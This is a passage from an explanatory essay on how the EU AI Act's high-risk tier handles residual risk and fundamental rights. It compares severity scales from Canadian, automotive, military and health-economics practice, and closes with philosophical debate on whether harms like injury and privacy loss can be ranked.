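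The requirement that a new use pose equal or greater risk also brings back the comparison that the list seemed to avoid. Annex III includes both the water supply and the scoring of exams, and Article 7 does not specify which entry a new use has to match. If it only has to match the mildest one, a great many uses would qualify. The Commission could compare similar uses, such as a new tool for screening tenants and credit scoring. That would work as long as the list already contains something similar, so it would be least useful for a new type of harm.

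### One tier, one set of requirements

If an AI tool that helps doctors find tumours and a filter for job applications are both high-risk, both need a risk management system, suitable and representative data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers apply these broad requirements in light of each product's intended purpose. For example, human oversight might mean having a radiologist look at every scan the tumour tool analyses, or having a recruiter read a sample of the applications the filter rejects.

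The data requirements avoid one weakness of the DIN rule, under which a module rated high-risk for one property could face requirements about other properties. Providers of both tools must look for biases that could endanger health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This part of the Act has no separate requirement for privacy, which is covered through risk management. The EU's data protection law still applies in full.

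The two products still do not have quite the same duties.

| | Tumour detection tool (medical device that needs outside assessment) | Filter for job applications |
|---|---|---|
| Way into the tier | Product law | List in Annex III |
| Who assesses it before sale | An independent body | The provider |
| Must the user tell people affected? | Not under the Act's rule for listed uses | Yes, applicants must learn that the system is in use |
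| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No | If the employer is a public body or provides public services |
| Start of the duties | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

The filter's provider can thus certify its own work, while the medical device needs an outside examiner. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, justifies this on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience with product safety and that the other risks are of a different nature. This reasoning is practical but fits poorly with the single tier, because the legislators put both kinds of risk on the same level and then doubted that the same inspectors could check them.

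The duties may differ more in future, because the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some requirements for regulated products where product law already protects health, safety or rights at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases.

### Acceptable residual risk

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in a single process. Providers identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, then evaluate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a busy doctor who relies too heavily on an AI's suggestions. Providers then take measures against the risks, test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and revise the analysis once they have data from actual use.

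Under Article 9(5), both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgement. In practice, the provider decides first, and a supervisory authority may later disagree.

Suppose the camera alarm is a high-risk medical device. After every improvement the manufacturer could think of, the alarm still misses some falls, could leak footage, and works less well for very small patients. Article 9 requires the manufacturer to judge whether each of these risks is acceptable, and whether all three together are. The legislators sorted uses into tiers without combining different harms, but the manufacturer has to combine them here and has no rule for doing so. Article 9(4) calls for "an appropriate balance" between measures, and the technical documentation must record any trade-offs in the design,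 but an inspector who reads it has no standard for judging them.

Medical device manufacturers already judge whether overall residual risk is acceptable by weighing it against the benefits. With a pacemaker, the patient who takes the risk usually also gets the benefit, whereas a hiring filter saves the employer time and rejected applicants are harmed by its errors. Article 9 does not mention benefits, so it leaves open whether the time saved should count.

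#### How much risk reduction is enough

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino examined the draft Act's requirement that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". They argued that this was unworkable if taken literally, because providers can nearly always do a little more. They preferred amendments from the European Parliament that introduced reasonableness. Drawing on negligence law and the rules for medical devices, they proposed that providers weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it and the benefits of the system. Because such judgments involve values, they also wanted detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected.

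The final text only partly adopted this approach. Article 9 now covers only risks that the provider can *reasonably* reduce through design or technical information. Providers must eliminate or reduce these risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The two phrases do not settle whether a reasonable provider would adopt a technically feasible measure that halved the number of leaks but doubled the price of the alarm. Article 9 also does not require providers to ask patients or job applicants what they would accept.

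One objection to a reasonableness test is that it lets companies decide how much other people's rights are worth. Supporters can answer that companies will make these judgments whatever the wording, and that an explicit test at least makes them write down their reasons. That is a good answer if someone independent reads those reasons, but for most listed uses, nobody outside the company has to do so before the product goes on sale.

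#### The tiers as zones of tolerable risk

Teichmann tries to supply the missing standard from safety engineering. British safety law uses the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Engineers divide risks into three zones. Risks in the top zone are intolerable and ruled out whatever the benefit. Those in the middle are allowed only if reducing them further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Those at the bottom are broadly acceptable and need little attention. Teichmann matches the Act's bans to the top zone, the high-risk tier to the middle, and the rest to the bottom.

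This gives Article 9 a recognisable purpose and explains why some practices are illegal while others are legal but expensive. But the match is imperfect in at least three ways.

The Act sorts uses by kind, whereas ALARP's zones sort risks by size, so an AI system for scoring vocabulary tests may be in the high-risk tier even if its risk belongs in ALARP's bottom zone. The Act's wording on feasibility is also stricter than ALARP, which allows cost as a defence. The newest ban does not fit Teichmann's description of banned practices as those that no reasonable mitigation could make acceptable. If an image generator could foreseeably produce sexual images of real people but is not intended to, its provider breaks the law only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, so mitigation decides whether such a system is in the top tier.

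Teichmann acknowledges that the Act has no numerical thresholds for bias or intrusions into privacy, and proposes the Charter and court decisions as reference points. Residual bias that led to systematic discrimination would then probably be unacceptable, which settles the clearest cases. But a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage can be lawful in the EU if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. A provider whose system shows a moderate gap between two groups would have to predict how a court would apply that test to employers it doesn't know.

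### Can a right be at risk like a finger in a machine?

The EU AI Act uses the instruments of product safety law, such as technical standards and checks before sale, to protect fundamental rights. In *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* (2025), Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue that product safety law and fundamental rights law follow different logics and do not combine easily.

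By testing a product before sale, a manufacturer can learn a lot about its safety but very little about whether it will violate somebody's privacy. A saw that can cut off fingers is dangerous in every workshop, and its maker can test the guard. Whether a camera violates a patient's privacy depends on where it hangs, who watches, what the patient agreed to and whether a less intrusive device would have worked. The same camera with the same error rate could be justified in intensive care but indefensible in a changing room.

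One reply is that the Act was never meant to protect rights on its own. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, and people whose rights a system violates can rely on them. On this view, the high-risk tier sets a minimum quality standard for systems that could seriously damage rights, and other laws determine whether a particular use is permissible. The European Commission's draft fits this reading, since it warns that listing a system among the examples does not make its use lawful.

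One can also reply that calling a small residual risk of discrimination acceptable does not have to mean that discrimination is acceptable. Regulators approve aircraft even though some will crash, and nobody thinks the approval makes crashes acceptable. Likewise, a provider can accept a small chance that its filter will discriminate and still accept that any victim has a claim.

This works well for accidents, such as a leak or an undetected fault in the training data, but less well for harms the provider already knows about. If tests show that an alarm misses far more falls among very small patients, the provider knows that those patients will get worse service. A camera that films people undressing every evening also causes a known harm. Calling these harms "residual risk" is misleading because they will definitely happen, and the provider has to justify them rather than estimate their likelihood.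 Some philosophers would add that certain rights limit what anyone may trade off.

So Almada and Petit's criticism is strongest where a system intrudes by design and weaker where a right depends on a component working properly, a distinction the Act does not make.

### What the impact assessment adds

Article 27 moves part of the work to the organisations that use a system, which the Act calls *deployers*. Before using a high-risk system from the list, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess its impact on fundamental rights. So must those who use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is excluded. The assessment has to describe

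- the process in which the deployer will use the system,
- how long and how often it will do so,
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect,
- the specific risks of harm to them,
- the arrangements for human oversight, and
- what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The Article 27 assessment supplies much of the context that a manufacturer lacks. A city that buys software for checking benefit claims, for example, knows which residents depend on the payments and how long a wrongly refused applicant would wait for a correction. The deployer must notify the supervisory authority of the results. But Article 27 has no severity scale or threshold, and it does not prescribe what follows if the risks are grave. It would not stop a deployer that accurately described a serious threat to privacy from going ahead.

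The duty also covers only systems that are high-risk because they are on the list. A public hospital that installs fall-detection cameras as a high-risk medical device does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment for them. It would need one if the cameras identified patients by their faces and were high-risk because of the list, even though they film in bedrooms in both cases. The hospital may well need a data protection impact assessment under the EU's data protection law, but that is a separate procedure and does not affect the tier.

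The Omnibus lets deployers refer to a data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template for Article 27, written with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version. The draft follows the list in the Act.

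### Dates, guidelines and the missing standard

The Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time.

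The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026 but didn't produce a draft until May. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

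Technical standards are further behind. A *harmonised standard* is one that European standards bodies have written at the Commission's request and the EU has listed in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the others, including the one on risk management (draft prEN 18228), were still in development.

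That standard matters most for Article 9, because many providers will do only what it requires. It can describe how to search for risks to rights, whom to involve and what to document. It is harder to say whether it should also define how much risk to a right is acceptable. If it does, a committee made up largely of technical experts will have decided something usually left to parliaments and courts. If it leaves the threshold to each provider, two manufacturers could follow the standard, accept very different intrusions into patients' privacy, and both claim to comply.

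## Rating injury, privacy loss and unfair treatment on one severity scale

Before the maker of the camera alarm can judge missed falls and leaked footage together, someone has to decide how bad each is. A *severity rating* is a grade for how bad one kind of harm would be. If a scale covers several properties, its grades have to match across them. Some schemes match grades by using the same words for every harm or by placing separate tables side by side. Others award points or convert every harm into one unit. The results differ considerably, even between two methods for the same car.

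### The same words for every harm

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate administrative decisions, such as those about benefits. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about countermeasures. The answers produce one of four impact levels. The level determines, for example, what kind of peer review the system needs and how much people must be involved in its decisions.

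The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists five areas in which departments grade the possible effect: rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; economic interests; and the environment. Two more questions cover how reversible the effect is and how long it would last.

| Question | Mildest answer | | | Gravest answer |
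|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on each of the five areas | Little to none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Can the effects be reversed? | Yes | Likely | With difficulty | No |
| How long could they last? | Briefly | Months, some longer | Years | Mostly for ever |

Reversibility and duration apply to any kind of harm, which makes them a good basis for a shared scale. A broken wrist heals in a few months, while nobody can take back copied footage of a patient undressing, so the footage is worse on both. But departments answer the question about each only once for the whole system, so one answer has to cover both health and privacy, even if the effects on health are brief and the effects on privacy are permanent.

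Each department decides for itself what counts as a "high" impact and writes down its reasons. The form does not define how a "high" impact on dignity compares with a "high" impact on health. Privacy and equality share a question, so a system that invades privacy but treats everyone alike could get the same grade as one that protects privacy but discriminates.

Answers earn points, up to a maximum for each part of the questionnaire.

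| Part | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I (little to no impact), 26–50% means Level II (moderate), 51–75% means Level III (high), and 76% or more means Level IV (very high). A department can earn up to 77 separate points for countermeasures, such as consulting outside groups or testing the data for bias. If it earns at least 80% of those points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score.

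Suppose a system scores 88 risk points, which is 88 / 169 = 52%, or Level III. With 62 countermeasure points (80.5%), the score drops to 88 × 0.85 = 74.8, which is 44%, or Level II. With 61 countermeasure points (79.2%), the system stays at Level III.

The severity of the harm has surprisingly little effect on this total, because all the impact questions together contribute at most 52 points, or 31%. A system with the most severe answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would be rated Level II, "moderate". In practice, such a system would score points on other questions too. The questions about data can contribute slightly more points than the questions about what happens to people.

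Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a real example of this. The department's system predicts whether recalculating an employment insurance claim would change the benefit, so that staff can close the claims for which it predicts no change. The system scored 30 points, of which 18 came from questions about data. The five areas of harm contributed one point each, for "little to no impact". An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 points, which makes the result 24%, or Level I. At that level the system needed no peer review and could make decisions without direct human involvement. Yet the worst case the department described was a claimant not receiving extra money they were entitled to.

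The Secretariat also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. Departments usually know whether their data come from several sources but are less likely to know whether a system treats some groups worse, so the instruction probably lowers unfairness scores the most. The staff responsible for the tool call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

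### Separate tables with the same grades

ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Its first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), is still current. According to Eaton's *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition* (2025), work on the second edition was due to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

Analysts who follow the standard describe what a successful attack could do to road users. They rate the damage separately for safety, finances, operation of the vehicle and privacy, using the same four grades for each (*Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 2026). An annex to the standard gives example criteria, summarised here.

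| Grade | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Life-threatening injuries (survival uncertain) or death | Losses the road user might not overcome | A core function fails | Significant or irreversible effect; highly sensitive data, easy to link to a person |
| Major | Life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Substantial losses the road user can overcome | An important function fails | Serious effect; data highly sensitive but hard to link, or sensitive and easy to link |
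| Moderate | Light or moderate injuries | Inconvenient losses | A function works less well | Inconvenience; data sensitive but hard to link, or not sensitive but easy to link |
| Negligible | No injuries | No real effect | No noticeable effect | No real effect; data not sensitive and hard to link |

The safety grades come from ISO 26262. LDRA, a supplier of software-testing tools, says the other columns extend the same principle, and thinks the standard treats risks to personal data as no less significant than risks to safety systems. The privacy criteria depend largely on the data, which analysts can examine in advance, but they can't know who will get hold of it. A home address, for example, is dangerous in the wrong hands for someone hiding from a violent former partner, though it is harmless for most drivers.

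None of the columns covers unfair treatment. Manufacturers may add categories, but whoever adds fairness would have to define "severe" unfairness and decide what injury it corresponds to.

Even the existing columns match only loosely. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) analyzes an attack that switches off a car's headlight. It rates the damage as major for safety and also major for operation, because the driver has to take the car to a mechanic. The operational rating is sensible within its own column, but the shared row equates a trip to the mechanic with a potentially fatal injury.

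The standard needs no justification for that comparison as long as the ratings are kept separate, as a profile. But analysts often want a single value to look up in a risk matrix along with the attack feasibility (how easily someone could carry out the attack). *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the standard's example.

| Impact | Feasibility very low | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
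| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix has one row for severe damage of every kind. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), for example, takes the highest of the four ratings as the overall impact. A severe privacy loss and a fatal crash then get the same risk value if the attacks are equally feasible, which treats the two harms as equally severe. Treating them this way can also affect engineering budgets. In slides by HORIBA MIRA (2026), a British vehicle engineering company, the impact rating helps to set a cybersecurity assurance level, which determines how thoroughly engineers have to work.

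### Exchange rates in points

HEAVENS, a method for the same kind of analysis, gives privacy much less weight. It is older than the standard, but Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting report that companies still commonly use it (*A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, 2025). Ansys' *Risk Graph*, a help page for security software, reproduces the grades and points from the HEAVENS project's documentation.

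| Grade | Safety | Financial damage | Privacy and legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Light or moderate injuries: 10 | Tolerable for the company: 10 | One person's privacy violated, without abuse of the data: 1 |
| Medium | Life-threatening injuries, survival probable: 100 | Substantial, but the company survives: 100 | One person's data abused, for instance to impersonate them: 10 |
| High | Life-threatening injuries (survival uncertain) or death: 1,000 | A threat to the company's existence: 1,000 | Several people's data abused: 100 |

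Operational problems earn the same points as privacy violations. From the table, one can read off what HEAVENS treats as equally bad:

- one stolen identity and one light or moderate injury
- the stolen identities of many drivers and one life-threatening injury that the victim will probably survive
- one death and the possible ruin of the company

A death counts ten times as much as the worst privacy violation. Analysts add up the points for an attack. A total of 1,000 or more makes the impact critical, the highest of five levels, and a total of 100 to 999 makes it high. An attack that only violates privacy can therefore never have a critical impact, however many people it affects and however easy it is.

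The HEAVENS documentation justifies the lower points on the grounds that privacy violations usually do not directly cause injury, financial loss or operational problems, although they may lead to fines or other damage. This reasoning rates a privacy loss mainly by its consequences. The rating also depends on who suffers them. Röttgermann and colleagues point out that financial damage in HEAVENS means damage to the organisation, whereas in ISO/SAE 21434 it means damage to the road user. Under HEAVENS, a leak that ruins the manufacturer can therefore score 1,100 points, 1,000 of them for the manufacturer's financial loss, while a leak that ruins the drivers but costs the manufacturer nothing scores 100.

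An advantage of HEAVENS is that anyone who disagrees with its weights can see and change them. The one-to-one rate in the risk matrix is just as much a choice, but it is easier to overlook.

Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021), in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, adapted the method to ISO/SAE 21434. They made the road user the main party whose damage counts and separated legislation from privacy. They also divided the total by the highest possible total, so that users can add categories without having to rewrite the thresholds. A result of 0.45 or more is severe, 0.05 or more is major and 0.01 or more is moderate. With the original weights, the worst privacy violation alone now comes to

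100 / 2,200 = 0.045,

which is moderate, the second-lowest of four grades. In the old version it reached the second-highest of five. A death alone comes to 1,000 / 2,200 = 0.4545, which is barely severe.

In an example about a truck's speed limiter, Lautenbach and colleagues add the fleet owner's finances as a fifth category, with the same weight as safety. They also reduce the weight of the driver's own finances. With these changes, the highest possible total is 2,300. Their example involves only light injuries, but a death alone would score 1,000 / 2,300 = 0.435 and be graded only as major. A death still counts ten times as much as a privacy violation, but its grade now depends on whose finances are also included in the scale.

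### Deaths and dollars in one row

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, uses the same four severity categories for harm to people, environmental damage and financial loss. The 2012 edition defines the categories as follows.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
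| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

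If the lower limits were prices, a death would cost $10 million and a lost working day $100,000. A hundred people each missing a day's work would then be as bad as one death, which few people would accept. The top category also has no upper limit, so one death gets the same rating as a hundred deaths.

It is fairer to read each row as a group of accidents that deserve a similar response. The military uses the severity category and a probability to decide how senior an official must be to accept a risk. A general can reasonably want to hear about both a death and the loss of a $10 million aircraft without thinking them equally bad. This defence works for any shared scale as long as the response suits every harm in the row. Requiring a senior official's approval meets that condition, but adding the ward robot's second camera did not.

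The standard has no column for privacy or unfair treatment. A hospital that adopted it could record a data leak only as a financial loss, based on the cost of compensation and repairs. Because the standard's monetary thresholds are fixed, inflation gradually lowers the real financial loss that is rated as severe as a death.

### Healthy years and money as common units

A common unit gives each harm an amount instead of a grade. Health economists use *health-adjusted life years*, which combine the length of life with its quality. For example, a patient who breaks a hip in an unnoticed fall and spends a year at half of full health loses half a healthy year. If another patient dies ten years early after a fall, the loss is equal to 20 such fractures. Unlike grades, these amounts can be added and multiplied, so the total reflects how many people are harmed.

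Economists put a monetary value on preventing deaths by studying how much people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, though none of them has agreed to die for that amount.

Both units capture a privacy loss only in part. Suppose 2,000 patients a year spend five days each under a camera, and the discomfort costs them 1% of their quality of life during that time. The total is

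2,000 × 5/365 × 0.01 = 0.27 healthy years,

or about half a hip fracture. The 1% is a guess that decides the result. More importantly, the calculation covers only what patients feel. If an employee secretly copies the footage and no patient ever finds out, the loss is zero, although most people would say that the employee has wronged them. With money, the answer depends on the question. Patients may pay little to keep footage private and still demand a great deal before they allow anyone to publish it. What they would pay also depends on what they can afford.

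Unfairness disappears more completely, because a total does not show who bears the loss. The patrol robot that detects very small patients poorly would score the same in healthy years as one that missed 1% of everybody's falls, provided the falls were equally harmful. An unfairly rejected job applicant who soon finds better-paid work has no financial loss. Economists can give extra weight to losses in disadvantaged groups, but somebody has to choose that weight, which then works as another exchange rate.

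A common unit is most useful for measuring the injuries and costs that follow from a leak or a biased decision. Sometimes these are large enough to settle a case. But a small total is no evidence that the intrusion or discrimination itself was minor.

### A rare fall and a constant camera

Most risk scales combine severity with likelihood, which suits some harms much better than others. Suppose a ward's 30 beds are occupied all year, which makes 10,950 patient-days. At five falls per 1,000 patient-days, the ward has about 55 falls a year. If the camera alarm misses 1% of them, it misses one roughly every two years.

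The filming has no comparable rate, because the number of "events" depends on whether the hospital counts one installation, 2,190 patients with five-day stays, or 10,950 days of filming. With any of these counts, the probability that the camera will film patients is 100%.

A security analysis may overlook the filming because attack feasibility depends on factors such as an attacker's skills, equipment and access, and the filming involves no attacker. If the review panel treats certainty as the highest feasibility, the filming scores 3 on the ISO/SAE 21434 matrix at moderate severity and 5 at severe. An unnoticed fall that could be fatal scores 2 if the panel gives it the lowest feasibility. Since the filming is certain, its rank depends entirely on the severity grade, the number with the least evidence behind it.

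Unfairness combines a possible harm to each individual with a certain disadvantage to the group. Worse detection may never affect a particular very small patient, since most of these patients never fall, but it puts them at a disadvantage as a group from the day the hospital switches the robot on. A panel that rates the individual's risk can therefore reach a far lower grade than one that rates the treatment of the group.

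One option is to leave likelihood out of the rating. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, which transfers car-security analysis to energy storage, omits it because feasibility depends on data from each site. The paper treats every threat as needing a response based on impact alone, and lists this as a limitation. Omitting likelihood loses nothing when rating constant filming, but for falls it removes the difference between an alarm that misses one fall in ten and one that misses one in a thousand.

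### Small harms to many people

Scales that grade the harm to one person can miss a large total harm spread across many people. In the ISO/SAE 21434 matrix, negligible damage always gets the lowest risk value, 1, so an intrusion that is negligible for each driver gets a 1 even if it is certain to affect a million drivers. HEAVENS distinguishes between privacy violations with one victim and those with several, but assigns the same 100 points whether there are two victims or two million. Canada's questionnaire includes the proportion of clients a system covers, not the number.

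The Canadian insurance system shows why the number of people affected matters. Since 2013, the department has had about 300,000 recalculations a year. If the system wrongly closed 1% of them and each claimant lost $200, 3,000 people would lose a total of $600,000 a year, although the effect on most of them might reasonably count as small. The department's safeguards include random checks by staff and a recalculation whenever a claimant asks about a file, but claimants who don't know that money is missing have no reason to ask.

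Unfair treatment can be even harder to notice. If a hiring filter lowers one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%, no applicant can tell the difference, but 100,000 applicants from that group will get 1,000 fewer interviews.

Small losses are also hard to add up. If a pointless consent form takes five minutes from each of a million people, the total is about nine and a half years of life. Few people would accept a fatal accident to spare everyone the form, even if the victim would otherwise have lived only another nine years. Privacy losses may also combine into a harm greater than their sum. One driver's location on one afternoon reveals little, while a year of locations for a whole city shows who visits which clinic and who meets whom. A useful rating would therefore separately state the harm to the worst-affected person and the number of people affected.

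### How far assessors agree

A shared severity scale is of little use if two panels would grade the same harm differently. The 90% agreement among the car engineers in *SAFARI* is little evidence that they would agree on how severe a leaked medical file is.

Evidence on rating unlike harms comes mostly from practitioners' reports and includes no comparable percentage. Lautenbach and colleagues draw on companies' experience with HEAVENS, where the main complaints were slow work and inconsistent results. Unclear guidance led to long discussions, and groups interpreted the same grades differently. Financial damage was especially hard to rate because it overlaps with all the other kinds of harm. An injury, a leak and a breakdown can all cost money, so groups have to decide whether to count that cost again as financial damage.

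Likelihood is also a matter of judgment, but assessors can break it into parts. In *Asset Identification and Impact Rating*, Bühl observes that two people who disagree about an attack's feasibility can find out whether they disagree about the attacker's skill, time or equipment, while people who disagree about severity usually just go on disagreeing. Bühl works for itemis, which sells software for such analyses, but has little commercial reason to call severity the most subjective step of the method. Breaking a judgment into parts doesn't remove every difference. Röttgermann and colleagues compared two ways of scoring identical sets of four judgments about an attack, and the feasibility grades matched in 189 of 256 possible cases, or 74%.

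Bühl also warns that analysts can disagree without anyone noticing. If one analyst counts only harm to road users and another also counts a fleet owner's lost business, both analyses look sound and use the same four words, but their grades are not comparable. The same would happen in the hospital if one panel considered only patients and another included the nurses whom the cameras also film.

The usual remedy is a catalogue that describes typical harms and gives each a fixed grade. Bühl reports research in which people without security expertise who used catalogues did about as well as experts who worked without one. But Bühl adds that a catalogue makes ratings consistent rather than objective. If the hospital's catalogue graded filming patients while they undress as a 2, every panel would agree on that grade, but the patients might still think it should be a 4.

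## Whether the values behind the ratings can be compared

If a hospital rates the filming of undressing patients as a 2 in its catalogue and the patients rate it as a 4, one side may be mistaken. It is also possible that neither is, because there may be no fact about how such an intrusion ranks against a broken bone. Philosophers disagree about whether values as different as health and privacy can always be ranked against each other.

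### Ranking without a common unit

Incommensurable things can still be easy to compare. In the first case discovered, the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the diagonal of a square to its side, yet the diagonal is obviously longer. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recounts this discovery and describes how Aristotle applied the idea to values. He denied that money could truly measure all of them, but hinted that an agreed currency might be good enough in practice.

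Values, too, can be ranked without a unit of measurement. Keeping a promise can be morally better than breaking it without being better by 2.34 units. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject describes this as a commonplace of measurement theory. Criticality grades need only an order, so the lack of a unit doesn't rule them out.

A scale of grades does assume that the order has no gaps. Any two harms on it are either in the same grade or in different grades, one of which is higher. The assumption fails if some harms are incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. (Terms vary here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for this stronger claim.)

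### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for such gaps starts from an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. It does not seem better, so the two careers are not equally good.

The argument also applies to harms. Suppose one patient breaks a wrist that takes 12 weeks to heal, and a stranger watches copied footage of another patient undressing. After long discussion, a panel concludes that neither harm is worse.

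1. The fracture is neither worse nor less bad than the leak.
2. A fracture that heals in 11 weeks is less bad than one that heals in 12.
3. The 11-week fracture is still not less bad than the leak. One week does not settle the matter.
4. So the 12-week fracture and the leak are not equally bad. If they were, anything less bad than that fracture would also be less bad than the leak, which contradicts step 3.

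The obvious objection is that the panel may not know which harm is worse. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) gives several replies. One is that somebody who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea can judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste this person has missed. But this reply covers only matters on which the person judging is the authority, which excludes the severity of other people's injuries.

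Another reply does not rely on a judgment about any particular pair. It considers fractures that take anywhere from a day to many years to heal, and assumes that a difference of one day or less can never turn a fracture from the lesser harm into the greater one. The shortest fracture is less bad than the leak and the longest is worse, so some fracture in between must be neither. If that fracture took 84 days to heal and were exactly as bad as the leak, a fracture of 83.5 days would be less bad than the leak and one of 84.5 days would be worse. Those two differ by only one day, which contradicts the assumption, so the 84-day fracture and the leak cannot be equally bad. Chang makes the same argument with dollars added to a salary.

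### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz concludes that the options are incomparable. People can still choose between them, because there are good reasons for each and no reason forbids either. Raz (1999) argues in *Incommensurability and agency* that reasons alone therefore cannot fully explain what people want. For example, a lawyer who could have been a musician has chosen law without discovering that it was better.

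Raz also thinks that refusing to compare is sometimes part of valuing something. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's account, they think that companionship and money do not belong on the same scale, not that companionship is worth more, and anyone who disagreed would be incapable of that kind of companionship. Many patients would react similarly to an offer of money for footage of them in the shower. But Chang points out that incomparability works in both directions, while these attitudes do not. People who would never sell a friendship would gladly give up money to keep one, which suggests that they rank friendship emphatically above money.

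Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but rejects Raz's conclusion, because it assumes that things can compare only as better, worse or equally good. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and the small-improvement argument suggests that they are not equally creative either. Talentlessi, an imaginary and dreadful sculptor, is clearly less creative than Mozart, but could be improved in tiny steps, one respect at a time, until the result is as good as Michelangelo. A tiny step in one respect surely cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so if Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo. Chang calls their relation, a fourth alongside better, worse and equally good, being *on a par*. Derek Parfit had earlier suggested that a poet and a novelist competing for a prize might be only roughly equal, even to a judge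 who knew all the facts.

Chang's argument by tiny steps resembles the old fallacy that, because losing one hair never makes a man bald, a man who loses all his hair one by one never becomes bald. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that Chang's argument contains a similar mistake, because "comparable with" is itself vague. Many steps can add up to a change even though no single step seems to make one.

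John Broome thinks vagueness also explains the original puzzle. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are. In the same way, "the leak is worse than the fracture" may be neither true nor false. If so, the panel was justified in saying only that the 11-week fracture is not *clearly* less bad than the leak, which is too weak for step 3.

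Broome's main argument for this view rests on the "collapsing principle": if harm A is clearly not worse than harm B, and it is unclear whether B is worse than A, then B is worse. This rules out incomparability. If some fractures were truly incomparable with the leak, slightly worse fractures would be borderline cases, where the leak is clearly not worse than the fracture but it is unclear whether the fracture is worse than the leak. By the principle, these fractures are clearly worse than the leak, so they cannot be borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle and considers Broome's argument weakened. A simpler argument survives. Everybody already accepts that words like "worse" are vague, so an explanation in terms of vagueness requires nothing new.

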